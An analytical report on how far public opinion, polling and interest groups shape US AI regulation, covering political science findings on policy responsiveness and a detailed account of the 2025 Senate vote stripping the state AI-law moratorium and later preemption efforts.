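| Question | AI | Top issue |
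|---|---|---|
| Very important to your vote (Pew, October 2026) | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| Should be a high priority for the next Congress (AP-NORC, October 2026) | about 40% | Cost of living, about 80% |
| One of the five most important issues (Navigator, December 2025) | 7% | Inflation, 57% |
| One of the two biggest issues (Echelon Insights, July 2026) | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |

The AP-NORC figures come from National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, and the 7% comes from Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025). The table can't show a trend, since each row comes from a different question. The low rankings date from July or earlier, before the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and before most of the fall campaign. AI may have risen in voters' rankings by November.

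Ratings and rankings differ on other issues too. In an April 2026 survey, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 70% of voters called health care very important, but only 13% of Democrats named it when asked to give their top issue in their own words. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent, but they were rating AI alone and didn't have to say what Congress should put aside to deal with it.

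State polling shows the same pattern for data centers. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed them in a Marquette poll but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy as a concern, according to The Free Press Journal. Some voters who named the cost of living may have been thinking of data centers, because many opponents blame them for higher electricity bills. Listing issues separately hides this overlap. A candidate who campaigns on power bills could win votes because of AI even if almost nobody names AI as a top issue.

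Even if voters rank AI low among issues, a small group that cares about it can decide a close race if its members will switch parties over it. Many probably won't, because the voters who care most about AI are disproportionately Democratic supporters whom Republicans have little hope of winning. In Pew Research Center's survey, AI was very important to 54% of people backing Democratic candidates and 34% of those backing Republicans. Voters who care about AI have more leverage in Democratic primaries, where they can change candidates without changing parties.

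Senior congressional staffers didn't expect AI to decide many votes in the 2026 midterms. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that spring that 6% of them put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation. A member whose advisers think this way has little electoral reason to resist party leaders or donors on an AI bill, regardless of how much support the bill has in polls.

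### Questions about a hypothetical vote

Advocates often try to show that an issue matters by asking people whether a politician's position on it would make them more or less likely to vote for her. The Demand Progress poll of December 2025 asked this about Democratic members of Congress who backed preemption. Sixty-one percent of Democrats answered "less likely", as did 68% of independents, according to Common Dreams. Only 15% of Democrats and 14% of independents answered "more likely".

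Voters who say they are "less likely" to vote for a legislator could mean a drop of any size. Imagine 1,000 Democrats who each have a 95% chance of voting for their representative. She backs the bill, and 610 of them truthfully say they are now less likely to vote for her. If the chance falls to 93% for each of the 610, she loses about 12 of an expected 950 votes. If it falls to 50%, she loses about 275, but the poll result is the same.

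Many respondents probably don't try to estimate the chance. Someone who dislikes the bill can express that in her answer only by saying she would be less likely to vote for its supporters. The result then mostly measures opposition to the bill a second time.

The question also gives respondents information that most voters would never have. To punish a member for a vote on preemption, voters have to learn that the vote took place and remember it until the election. Poll respondents answer seconds after learning of the vote, and they are told nothing about the member's record on prices or health care that they could weigh against it.

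Party labels can raise the numbers too. Demand Progress (2025) also asked about "your member of Congress", without naming a party, and none of the five answer options drew more than 25% of respondents. The next question told Democrats that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans before asking what Democratic leaders should do. Many Democrats would oppose a bill described that way even if they knew little about AI.

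In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This is weak evidence of how they would vote, because a candidate on a real ballot would have a party, and most voters would choose by party.

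Hypothetical questions are still useful for comparing positions. If far more people say they would punish a vote for preemption than a vote against it, a legislator can tell which vote is riskier, but not whether she would lose her seat over either. To estimate that, researchers could run a conjoint experiment that compares candidates instead of proposals and randomly varies each candidate's party, economic policy and position on AI. Respondents would then have to weigh a candidate's position on AI against other things they want.

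## Whether American legislators follow public opinion

Political scientists have compared thousands of government decisions with what the public wanted at the time. Their results give a rough idea of how often a popular AI rule would become law if AI were an ordinary issue.

The best-known study is also among the most pessimistic about voters' influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 national poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific changes in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the rich and had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

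When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens alone, their support predicted which changes the government adopted. They then put all three influences into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, and the effect of average citizens almost disappeared:

| Whose preferences | Effect when considered alone | Effect with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
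| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In this model, a policy change had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. It was 16% when five powerful interest groups strongly opposed the change and none favored it, and 47% when interest groups strongly favored it.

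### When the rich and the middle disagree

The regression can't easily separate the influence of average citizens from that of affluent ones because the two groups usually want the same things. Even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, the correlation between the groups' preferences was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If both groups favor a bill and Congress passes it, the result doesn't show which group Congress was following.

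Bashir (2015) tested how serious this problem is by generating artificial data in which he set each group's true influence. When he set average citizens' influence at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. So Gilens and Page could have missed a substantial effect, but Bashir didn't show that they had. By his own estimate, a true value of 0.41 was only about 40% as likely as 0.03 to produce their result.

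A simpler approach is to count who won when the groups disagreed. Bashir found 185 such cases in the data, and average citizens got their way in 47% of them. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, also reconsidered the Gilens and Page study. It found that the rich and the middle agreed about 90% of the time and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on campaign money. The two counts probably cover much the same cases, so they aren't independent findings.

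Average citizens could also win about half of the disagreements without having half of the influence. About two-thirds of the proposed changes in the data failed, so someone who opposed all of them would have gotten their way two-thirds of the time without influencing anyone. Bashir notes that when average and affluent citizens disagreed, average citizens preferred the status quo more often, which would have raised their win rate in the same way.

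Enns raises a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), which is that income groups can support policies at different levels but still rank them in the same order. Suppose 70% of middle-income people favor one policy and 50% favor another, while among affluent people the figures are 60% and 40%. A government that listened only to the affluent would still put the first policy ahead of the second, as the middle would want. Enns found that even where the groups' levels of support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if policymakers had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. If so, ordinary people could still lack influence, but they lose less from lacking it than Gilens and Page suggest.

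Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 in *The Party or the Purse?* and considered partisan bias alongside income. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

For AI, the conflict between the public and organized companies probably matters more than the one between income groups. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-off people seem to care somewhat less than others about AI safety rules, but there is little sign that they oppose them. In the Gilens and Page model, strong support from the affluent raises a proposal's chances by about as much as strong opposition from interest groups lowers them. A federal AI rule with strong affluent support and strong interest-group opposition would therefore have roughly a 30% chance of adoption within four years. This benchmark is rough because it adds two separate estimates from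 data that end in 2002, and because real AI bills usually have organized groups on both sides.

Business groups had nearly twice the total effect of mass-membership groups such as unions. Gilens and Page attribute most of this advantage to the fact that about twice as many business groups were active on a typical issue and they seldom opposed each other. An individual business group had about as much influence as an individual mass-membership group. AI companies that take opposite sides on a bill would lose part of that advantage.

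### Most changes fail, including popular ones

Gilens and Page found that the federal government adopted about 30% of the policy changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted, and about 43% of those that 80% wanted. Even changes with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups succeeded only 56% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute these low rates partly to the constitutional division of power and partly to congressional rules that let minorities block bills.

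Based on these data, a federal safety requirement with 78% support would be more likely to fail than to pass. A preemption bill would also change existing policy, so it could fail even if no legislator considered voters. Its defeat is better evidence of electoral pressure if the bill had enough votes to pass and lost them after the public began to pay attention.

### What happens in the states

State governments face fewer obstacles than Congress, but they don't reliably adopt the policies that majorities want either. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies in areas such as abortion, health care and education. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Yet states where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it.

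These two findings are compatible. If states adopted a certain rule only when at least 65% of their residents wanted it, opinion would matter a great deal, but every state with support between 50% and 65% would be going against its majority. If AI rules work like this, the difference between 55% and 75% support could decide whether a state acts, even though a majority wants the rule in both cases.

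Lax and Phillips also found that policy matched opinion more often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later article about immigration and health care in the states, confirmed with newer data that many policies go against the majority. It also reports that the match between policy and opinion improved somewhat over time on seven salient policies, and that states were more likely to move toward the majority's position when the majority was large. The majority in favor of AI testing is large enough to meet that condition, but voters ranked AI low in mid-2026, so it is less clear whether the issue is salient enough.

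Individual legislators' votes match public opinion somewhat more often than policies do. Matsusaka (2025) used referendums that citizens had forced on new state laws to measure what voters in each district wanted. Legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. An earlier version of the paper covered 32 laws in nine states and 4,094 legislative votes.

Referendum votes measure opinion better than polls do, although the campaign before a referendum may change minds after the legislators have voted. The 66% is best compared with the 50% that legislators would average by voting at random. It also overstates how much they respond to voters, because conservative districts tend to elect conservatives who would vote the same way whatever their constituents thought.

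State policy seems to follow opinion over longer periods. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, studied the states from 1936 to 2014 and found that the liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in the liberalism of its policies, more strongly on social issues than on economic ones. Large shifts came from many small steps over years. Changes in party control of government accounted for only a fraction of the policy response, so Caughey and Warshaw infer that much of it came from sitting officials who adapted.

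Legislators' slow response to public opinion could help explain why states passed AI laws in 2025 and 2026 when public concern had been high since 2023. But Caughey and Warshaw measured general liberalism over eight decades, and nobody can yet check whether legislators respond the same way to a single new issue.

They found no sign that campaign finance regulations affected how responsive states were to public opinion. This is some reason to doubt that heavy spending by AI companies will stop legislators from responding to voters, though the data end before those companies became large political spenders.

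### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper used fights over corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan to explain when business gets its way. Few voters follow such rules, and managers understand them far better than most politicians or journalists do. Legislators need the managers' expertise and risk little by deferring to them. Culpepper calls this quiet politics, and business usually wins. Once an issue attracts sustained public attention, legislators can lose votes by deferring to business, and expertise and lobbying help business less. Business can still win, but it has to persuade more people.

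Gilens and Page summarize a similar, earlier argument by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when few people are involved in a conflict and few can see it. Every issue in Gilens and Page's own data was prominent enough for a national pollster to ask about, yet they still found almost no independent influence for average citizens. AI regulation reached that level of prominence years ago, but if attention gives voters power, an issue probably needs much more of it than that.

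AI regulation is well suited to quiet politics because its effects depend so much on details. A law may apply only above a certain amount of computing power, or require a company to report "incidents" under a definition that few people have read. A legislator could vote for a bill called an AI safety act and let an amendment exempt most of the models that worry her constituents. As voters pay more attention to AI, companies will probably find it harder to defeat such a bill but keep much of their influence over its definitions and penalties.

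Where a proposal appears should matter for the same reason. Companies should find it easier to win preemption through a clause in a long spending bill than through a separate bill that requires every member to cast a recorded vote. Opponents therefore have an incentive to separate the clause and publicize it. The Senate's vote on the moratorium is a natural test of these predictions.

Attention to data centers, however, may leave rules on model testing no better known than before. Publicity also draws in child-safety groups, unions and rival companies, which might defeat a company without help from voters. And it can lead party leaders to take opposite sides, which would leave legislators facing a conflict between their party's voters and the majority of the public.

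### What legislators think voters want

Legislators can respond only to what they believe voters think, and those beliefs are often wrong. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys from 2012 and 2014 that asked 3,765 state-level politicians how much support nine policies had in their districts. Politicians of both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. One probable reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

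In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staffers and found that they, too, misjudged constituents' opinions. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had more distorted views. Staffers' own preferences also influenced their guesses.

If the same errors affect AI policy, many legislators will underestimate how much their voters want regulation, because opposition to regulating business is usually a conservative position. Staffers who learn about AI mainly from the companies that build it would be especially likely to underestimate it. But neither study asked about AI, which divides left and right less clearly than many of the issues they covered. An office that hears mostly from worried parents could instead overestimate support for a strict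 law.

Legislators can also misjudge how much voters care about an issue, though the congressional staffers who ranked AI low in the Punchbowl News survey were in line with polls of voters at the time. Either kind of error makes it harder to tell whether electoral pressure works. A legislator who votes against her district's opinion may not fear its voters, or she may fear them but be misinformed. Researchers could test for misinformation by giving randomly chosen legislators accurate polls of their own districts. If those legislators then voted differently on AI from colleagues who received no polls, misperception had been weakening the pressure.

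### What officials themselves think about AI

Officials may support AI regulation because they believe in it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who said the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

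Across the two surveys, 72% of these officials also favored regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% favored auditing hiring systems for bias. Hatz and colleagues note that the parties differed more over policy than over what AI would do.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest. It predates the main disputes over preemption and frontier models, and it didn't include the state legislators and members of Congress who decide them. Most of the officials surveyed (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they could support regulation without having to write it or deal with lobbyists.

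Still, the results are consistent with the same news having shifted the views of officials and the public in the same direction. If state legislators reacted the same way, they would pass popular AI laws even without expecting to face voters again.

Officials may not hold such convictions through long negotiations over details. Of the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. A legislator who feels poorly informed needs someone to explain what a computing threshold does or which tests are feasible, and AI companies can offer that help.

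### Predictions for AI policy

The fights over AI laws offer several ways to tell these explanations apart:

- **Attention.** If quiet politics describes AI, companies should lose ground on the same proposal as coverage grows, and more on recorded votes than in private drafting. If attention makes no difference, their success should depend on how many organized groups are on each side.
- **Conviction.** Legislators who act on their own beliefs, unlike those who fear voters, should vote the same way whether or not they face reelection.
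- **Perception.** Legislators who learn that their district feels strongly about AI should change position more often than those who already knew. A sudden change after a flood of calls from constituents would fit this pattern, though the callers may not be typical voters.
- **Adaptation.** If incumbents adapt, as Caughey and Warshaw infer, states should pass AI laws without first replacing many legislators. If voters get their way mainly by electing new people, the laws should come after elections that change who holds power.

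## The 99–1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws

At 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from President Trump's main tax and spending bill, according to the floor log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025). Microsoft, Meta and several White House officials had wanted the moratorium, and a poll in May had found most voters against it. Two days before the vote, however, a five-year version had seemed likely to pass. Public opinion can hardly have changed much in that time, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that voters limit what AI developers can do.

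### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the first version of the moratorium on May 11, 2025, in its part of the budget bill. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing any rule on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The ban covered existing and future laws. The Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into 'big, beautiful bill' could be deleted* reports that the bill ran to more than 1,000 pages and that the House passed it by a single vote on May 22. Members were voting on a package of taxes and spending, so the bill's passage is little evidence of how many of them wanted the moratorium.

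Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation to avoid the 60-vote threshold, and the House's plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken the Byrd Rule's limits on non-budgetary provisions. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His June 5 text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to a federal broadband program and offered it only to states that paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

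The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the provision after the committee specified that the condition did not cover all of the program's existing $42 billion, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) that by June 25 Cruz had relabeled the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause".

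Whether the pause was really voluntary depended on how much money a state would lose by refusing it. Divided evenly among the 50 states, the new fund came to $10 million each, which California could have given up to keep its AI laws. The existing broadband money came to about $850 million per state, which few governors could have turned down.

Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the larger sum was at stake because the federal government could take back money it had already promised to states and attach the AI condition when it awarded the money again. Cruz kept denying this. The last version of his text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), partly supports him, because the pause applied only to states that accepted some of the $500 million. But a state that accepted and then enforced its AI laws could lose "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text didn't limit that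 penalty to the new money.

### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the provision's loudest Republican critic. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent, with the backing of Nashville's country music industry. On June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. It shortened the pause from ten years to five and exempted some kinds of state law, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

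The exemption let a state enforce such a law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Within hours Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, argued that this condition would probably defeat the exemption. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could well call that disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock thought a judge was unlikely to apply the condition only to the last item on the list, the common law, because a comma comes before the condition. They also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing a law the companies considered too burdensome.

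Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favored the moratorium, argued instead that the clause's longer list made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive, according to Reason.

For frontier developers, the omissions from the list mattered more than the clause. The compromise had no exemption for state laws that specifically targeted AI models, such as a law requiring safety tests for the most capable ones. Any state that took the money would have had to stop enforcing such a law for five years. If the deal had held and its exemptions had worked as Blackburn intended, states could have kept their rules on children and musicians while many of them gave up the power to regulate how companies build frontier models.

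### The last night

The compromise lasted about a day. A coalition of more than 130 organizations objected that states would now have to prove their child-safety laws didn't unduly burden AI, according to *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of criticism that the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats compiled. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise on Monday night and then joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole section.

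Cruz took the floor at 4:04 a.m. and said that the deal would have passed easily, that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and that "outside interests" had opposed it. He blamed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader, among others. Brown and O'Brien (2025) point out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican state officials who had also opposed it.

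Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call, and Cruz voted with 98 others to remove his own provision.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post, says he was voting against all amendments on principle. That is nearly right, since the Congressional Record shows that he opposed almost every amendment around that time, but he did vote to waive a budget rule for one on teachers' tax deductions. He also opposed the bill as a whole and had just announced that he would not run again. His vote is therefore poor evidence that he wanted the moratorium.

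### Who opposed it and who wanted it

Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors. State legislators from all 50 states also objected, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

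Child-safety groups and bereaved parents were prominent in the campaign against the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity." On the populist right, the podcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis called the moratorium a "clear giveaway to tech giants", according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

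AI safety advocates also opposed the moratorium, but most of the public argument was about children, artists, deepfakes and the powers of the states. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how senators would treat a law on testing frontier models.

The moratorium was the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who advised Trump on technology, also backed it, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Trump never said anything specific about it in public.

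Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a May hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up" around the country, though most were only proposals. Reason magazine put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100.

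Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that TechNet, an industry association, said a pause would help Congress write national rules. Blackburn's floor speech was partly a response to this argument. She listed bills on online privacy and AI-generated likenesses that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states were the ones protecting people. Given that record, a company that promises federal rules later is asking for a lot of trust. The moratorium was also an unusually bold request, because Congress rarely preempts state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a bill with some federal rules would fail too.

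### A poll commissioned by an opponent

On May 29, a week after the House vote, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media released an Echelon Insights poll of 1,022 voters on the ban. According to the group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), 59% opposed putting a provision in the budget bill that would prevent states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Fifty-two percent of voters said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15% said more likely.

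The sponsor opposed the ban and had led 77 organizations earlier that month in asking Congress to reject it. Another of its questions used wording that encouraged agreement, and 81% agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." The 22-point gap between this result and the 59% gives a rough idea of how much favorable wording can add.

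The lower figure is easier to believe, and it fits an independent survey. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. After the Senate vote, they noted that lawmakers had ended up on the public's side, but left open what had motivated the lawmakers.

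The Echelon poll also measured opinion of the ten-year ban, before Cruz and Blackburn shortened it to five years and exempted child-safety laws. Ninety-three percent of respondents worried about children seeing sexualized AI content. Many of them might have accepted the five-year pause if a senator they trusted had told them it exempted child-safety laws.

### Polls, letters and phone calls

Neither Blackburn nor Cruz mentioned a poll on the Senate floor. Blackburn said she regretted that they had not found a compromise to protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had raised concerns. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a statement from her office, said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". This is consistent with concern about voters,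 but the people she named on the floor were officials.

Another senator, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, did cite polls that night. Immediately before the moratorium came up, he offered an amendment to halve Medicare drug prices and extend the program to dental, hearing and vision care. He told the Senate that "poll after poll" found more than 80% support for both parts. The amendment failed 47 to 53 at 4:03 a.m., without a single Republican vote. If that much public support moved no Republicans, the smaller majority against the moratorium in polls is unlikely to have moved 52 of them on its own twenty minutes later.

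Phone calls to senators may have had more effect than polls. Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty", according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. He later told The Verge that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators. Davis was promoting his own campaign, so he may have exaggerated the numbers. If they are accurate and every contact went to a Republican, each of the 53 Republican senators received about 170 on average. An office would notice that many calls if they came within a day or two, though the callers would be a tiny fraction of a state's voters.

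People who act on a request from Bannon's show tend to be strong Trump supporters who vote in Republican primaries, so those callers were probably not typical voters. Calls from conservatives usually push Republican politicians away from regulation, but these calls opposed what the technology companies wanted.

According to The Verge, Davis and Bannon also privately offered to support Blackburn if she left the deal and pleaded with Trump's team to keep him quiet about it. His silence may have mattered as much as the calls. If Trump had publicly demanded the moratorium, Republicans who voted to remove it would have risked angering many of the same primary voters.

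### How many senators opposed it before the last night

The 99–1 tally greatly overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, a senator who voted to keep it gained nothing and gave a future opponent material for an attack ad. Senators' earlier positions are a better guide, and they suggest a very close contest.

An amendment needs a majority, and a tie defeats it, as happened that night to an amendment on school vouchers. Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and their allies held 47. If all 47 voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to join them. With three, the vote would have been 50–50, and the moratorium would have stayed in the bill unless Vice President JD Vance voted to remove it.

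After Blackburn left the deal, the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. Cruz told him "the night is young". Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the provision since the Senate debate began. The outcome may have depended on one person. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said after his side won that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

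Published accounts identify at least five Republicans who did more than vote for removal:

| Senator | What they did | Next Senate election |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Opposed it, made the deal with Cruz, then left it | 2030 |
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Planned his own attempt to remove it | 2030 |
| Rand Paul, Kentucky | Opposed it as federal overreach | 2028 |
| Susan Collins, Maine | Co-sponsored the amendment to remove it | 2026 |
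| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Co-sponsored the amendment to remove it | 2028 |

*Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (Communications Daily, 2025) reports Hawley's plan and notes that on the last day his office would not say whether he still meant to go ahead. Reason reports Paul's position. *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (Communications Daily, 2025) lists Collins as a co-sponsor. The Congressional Record also lists Murkowski, though she may have signed on after the result was clear.

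With the Democrats, these five make 52 senators, which is a majority but far short of 99. Some of the remaining Republicans surely wanted the moratorium and others quietly disliked it, but the roll call doesn't show which were which.

The vote suggests that senators saw more danger in being on record for the moratorium than against it. Once the moratorium was lost, a Republican who cared only about pleasing Microsoft and Meta could have voted to keep it without changing the result, but almost none did. But this evidence is weakened by the fact that Cruz himself had just proposed adopting the amendment to remove it, and loyal Republicans may simply have followed him.

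### What moved the few who mattered

Fear of losing a general election does not appear to have driven the opposition, since senators in competitive states were not the first to move. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul all came from safely Republican states, and none of them faced a Senate election before 2028. Collins, the only one of the five up for reelection in 2026, represented a state that often votes Democratic, and she became a co-sponsor only at the end.

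Republican primaries, which matter most in safe states, fit the pattern better, and Bannon and Davis were speaking to the people who vote in them. Blackburn's run for governor of Tennessee, which she announced in August 2025, would help explain her attention to the state's musicians and officials. But she had worked on children's online safety for years, so she may have done the same without an election ahead.

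The most direct evidence concerns state authority. Republican senators objected that their own states had valuable AI laws, according to Axios, and Paul wanted states to be free to experiment. Blackburn said she abandoned the deal because of state officials' concerns. This explanation overlaps with voter influence, since governors and most attorneys general are also elected statewide and may have been passing on what they heard from voters. But they would have had reason to defend their powers even if no voter had called. The two motives can't be separated here because voters and state officials wanted the same outcome.

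The broadband money added to the opposition Cruz faced but didn't start it. Tying the moratorium to the broadband program "backfired", according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), because groups could warn every state that its whole grant was at risk. The 77 organizations had already opposed the House version in May, before any money was attached, and Blackburn didn't cite broadband as a reason for leaving the deal.

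Organized interests explain the terms of the compromise better than public opinion does. The exemptions closely matched the demands of child-safety groups and the music industry, while frontier safety, which had no comparable advocate among the Republican holdouts, got no exemption. Business, usually united, was also divided, with Tennessee's music industry opposing Silicon Valley.

The companies also did best when the fewest people were paying attention. They won in a committee draft and a 1,000-page bill, but lost when the Senate took a separate recorded vote after weeks of publicity. Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts this pattern, but so does a simple count of organized groups, because the opposing coalitions grew along with the publicity.

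The moratorium was a small part of a bill that Republican leaders badly wanted to pass before July 4. Hours after the vote on the moratorium, they still lacked the 50 votes they needed for the whole package, according to The Washington Times (2025). Dropping the AI provision removed a major obstacle for some conservatives, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. In the House, which had passed the first version by one vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the members threatening to oppose the final bill if it included the moratorium. Republican leaders therefore had good reason to drop the moratorium, whether or not they thought voters cared about it.

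This pressure explains why the moratorium's supporters gave up so completely, and it accounts for much of the gap between 52 and 99. It doesn't explain why Blackburn and the others objected. Collins and Paul still opposed the bill after the moratorium was removed, so removing it didn't win every objector's vote. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 at about noon, with Vance breaking the tie.

The moratorium had its best chance as part of the same budget bill, where it needed only a majority and fell about one Republican vote short. A separate bill banning state AI laws would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven Democrats. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee that wrote the original ban, said after the vote that he would keep working to override state laws.

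## Attempts to override state AI laws after the Senate vote

In the 17 months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, supporters of preemption tried again through a defense bill, an executive order, a federal agency and several House proposals. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law, and the House proposals had come to offer supporters of regulation much more than the moratorium had.

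### The 2025 defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so legislators often try to attach unrelated measures to it. On November 18, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering adding a ban on state AI regulation to the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The same day, Trump urged House Republicans to put the ban in the defense bill "or pass a separate Bill." Scalise soon gave up on adding it, conceding that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for it, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports. The provision never became law.

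Preemption failed a second time even though Trump openly asked for it. His public silence had been one explanation for the first defeat, because it made the moratorium easier for Republicans to oppose. Transformer attributes the second defeat to much the same coalition as before and notes that the plan again lacked a meaningful federal standard.

The attempt to override state AI laws through the defense bill ended without a recorded vote, so it's unclear how many Republicans would have opposed it. Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill was subject to the Senate's 60-vote threshold, so the plan could have failed even if no Republican feared the voters.

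### Acting without Congress

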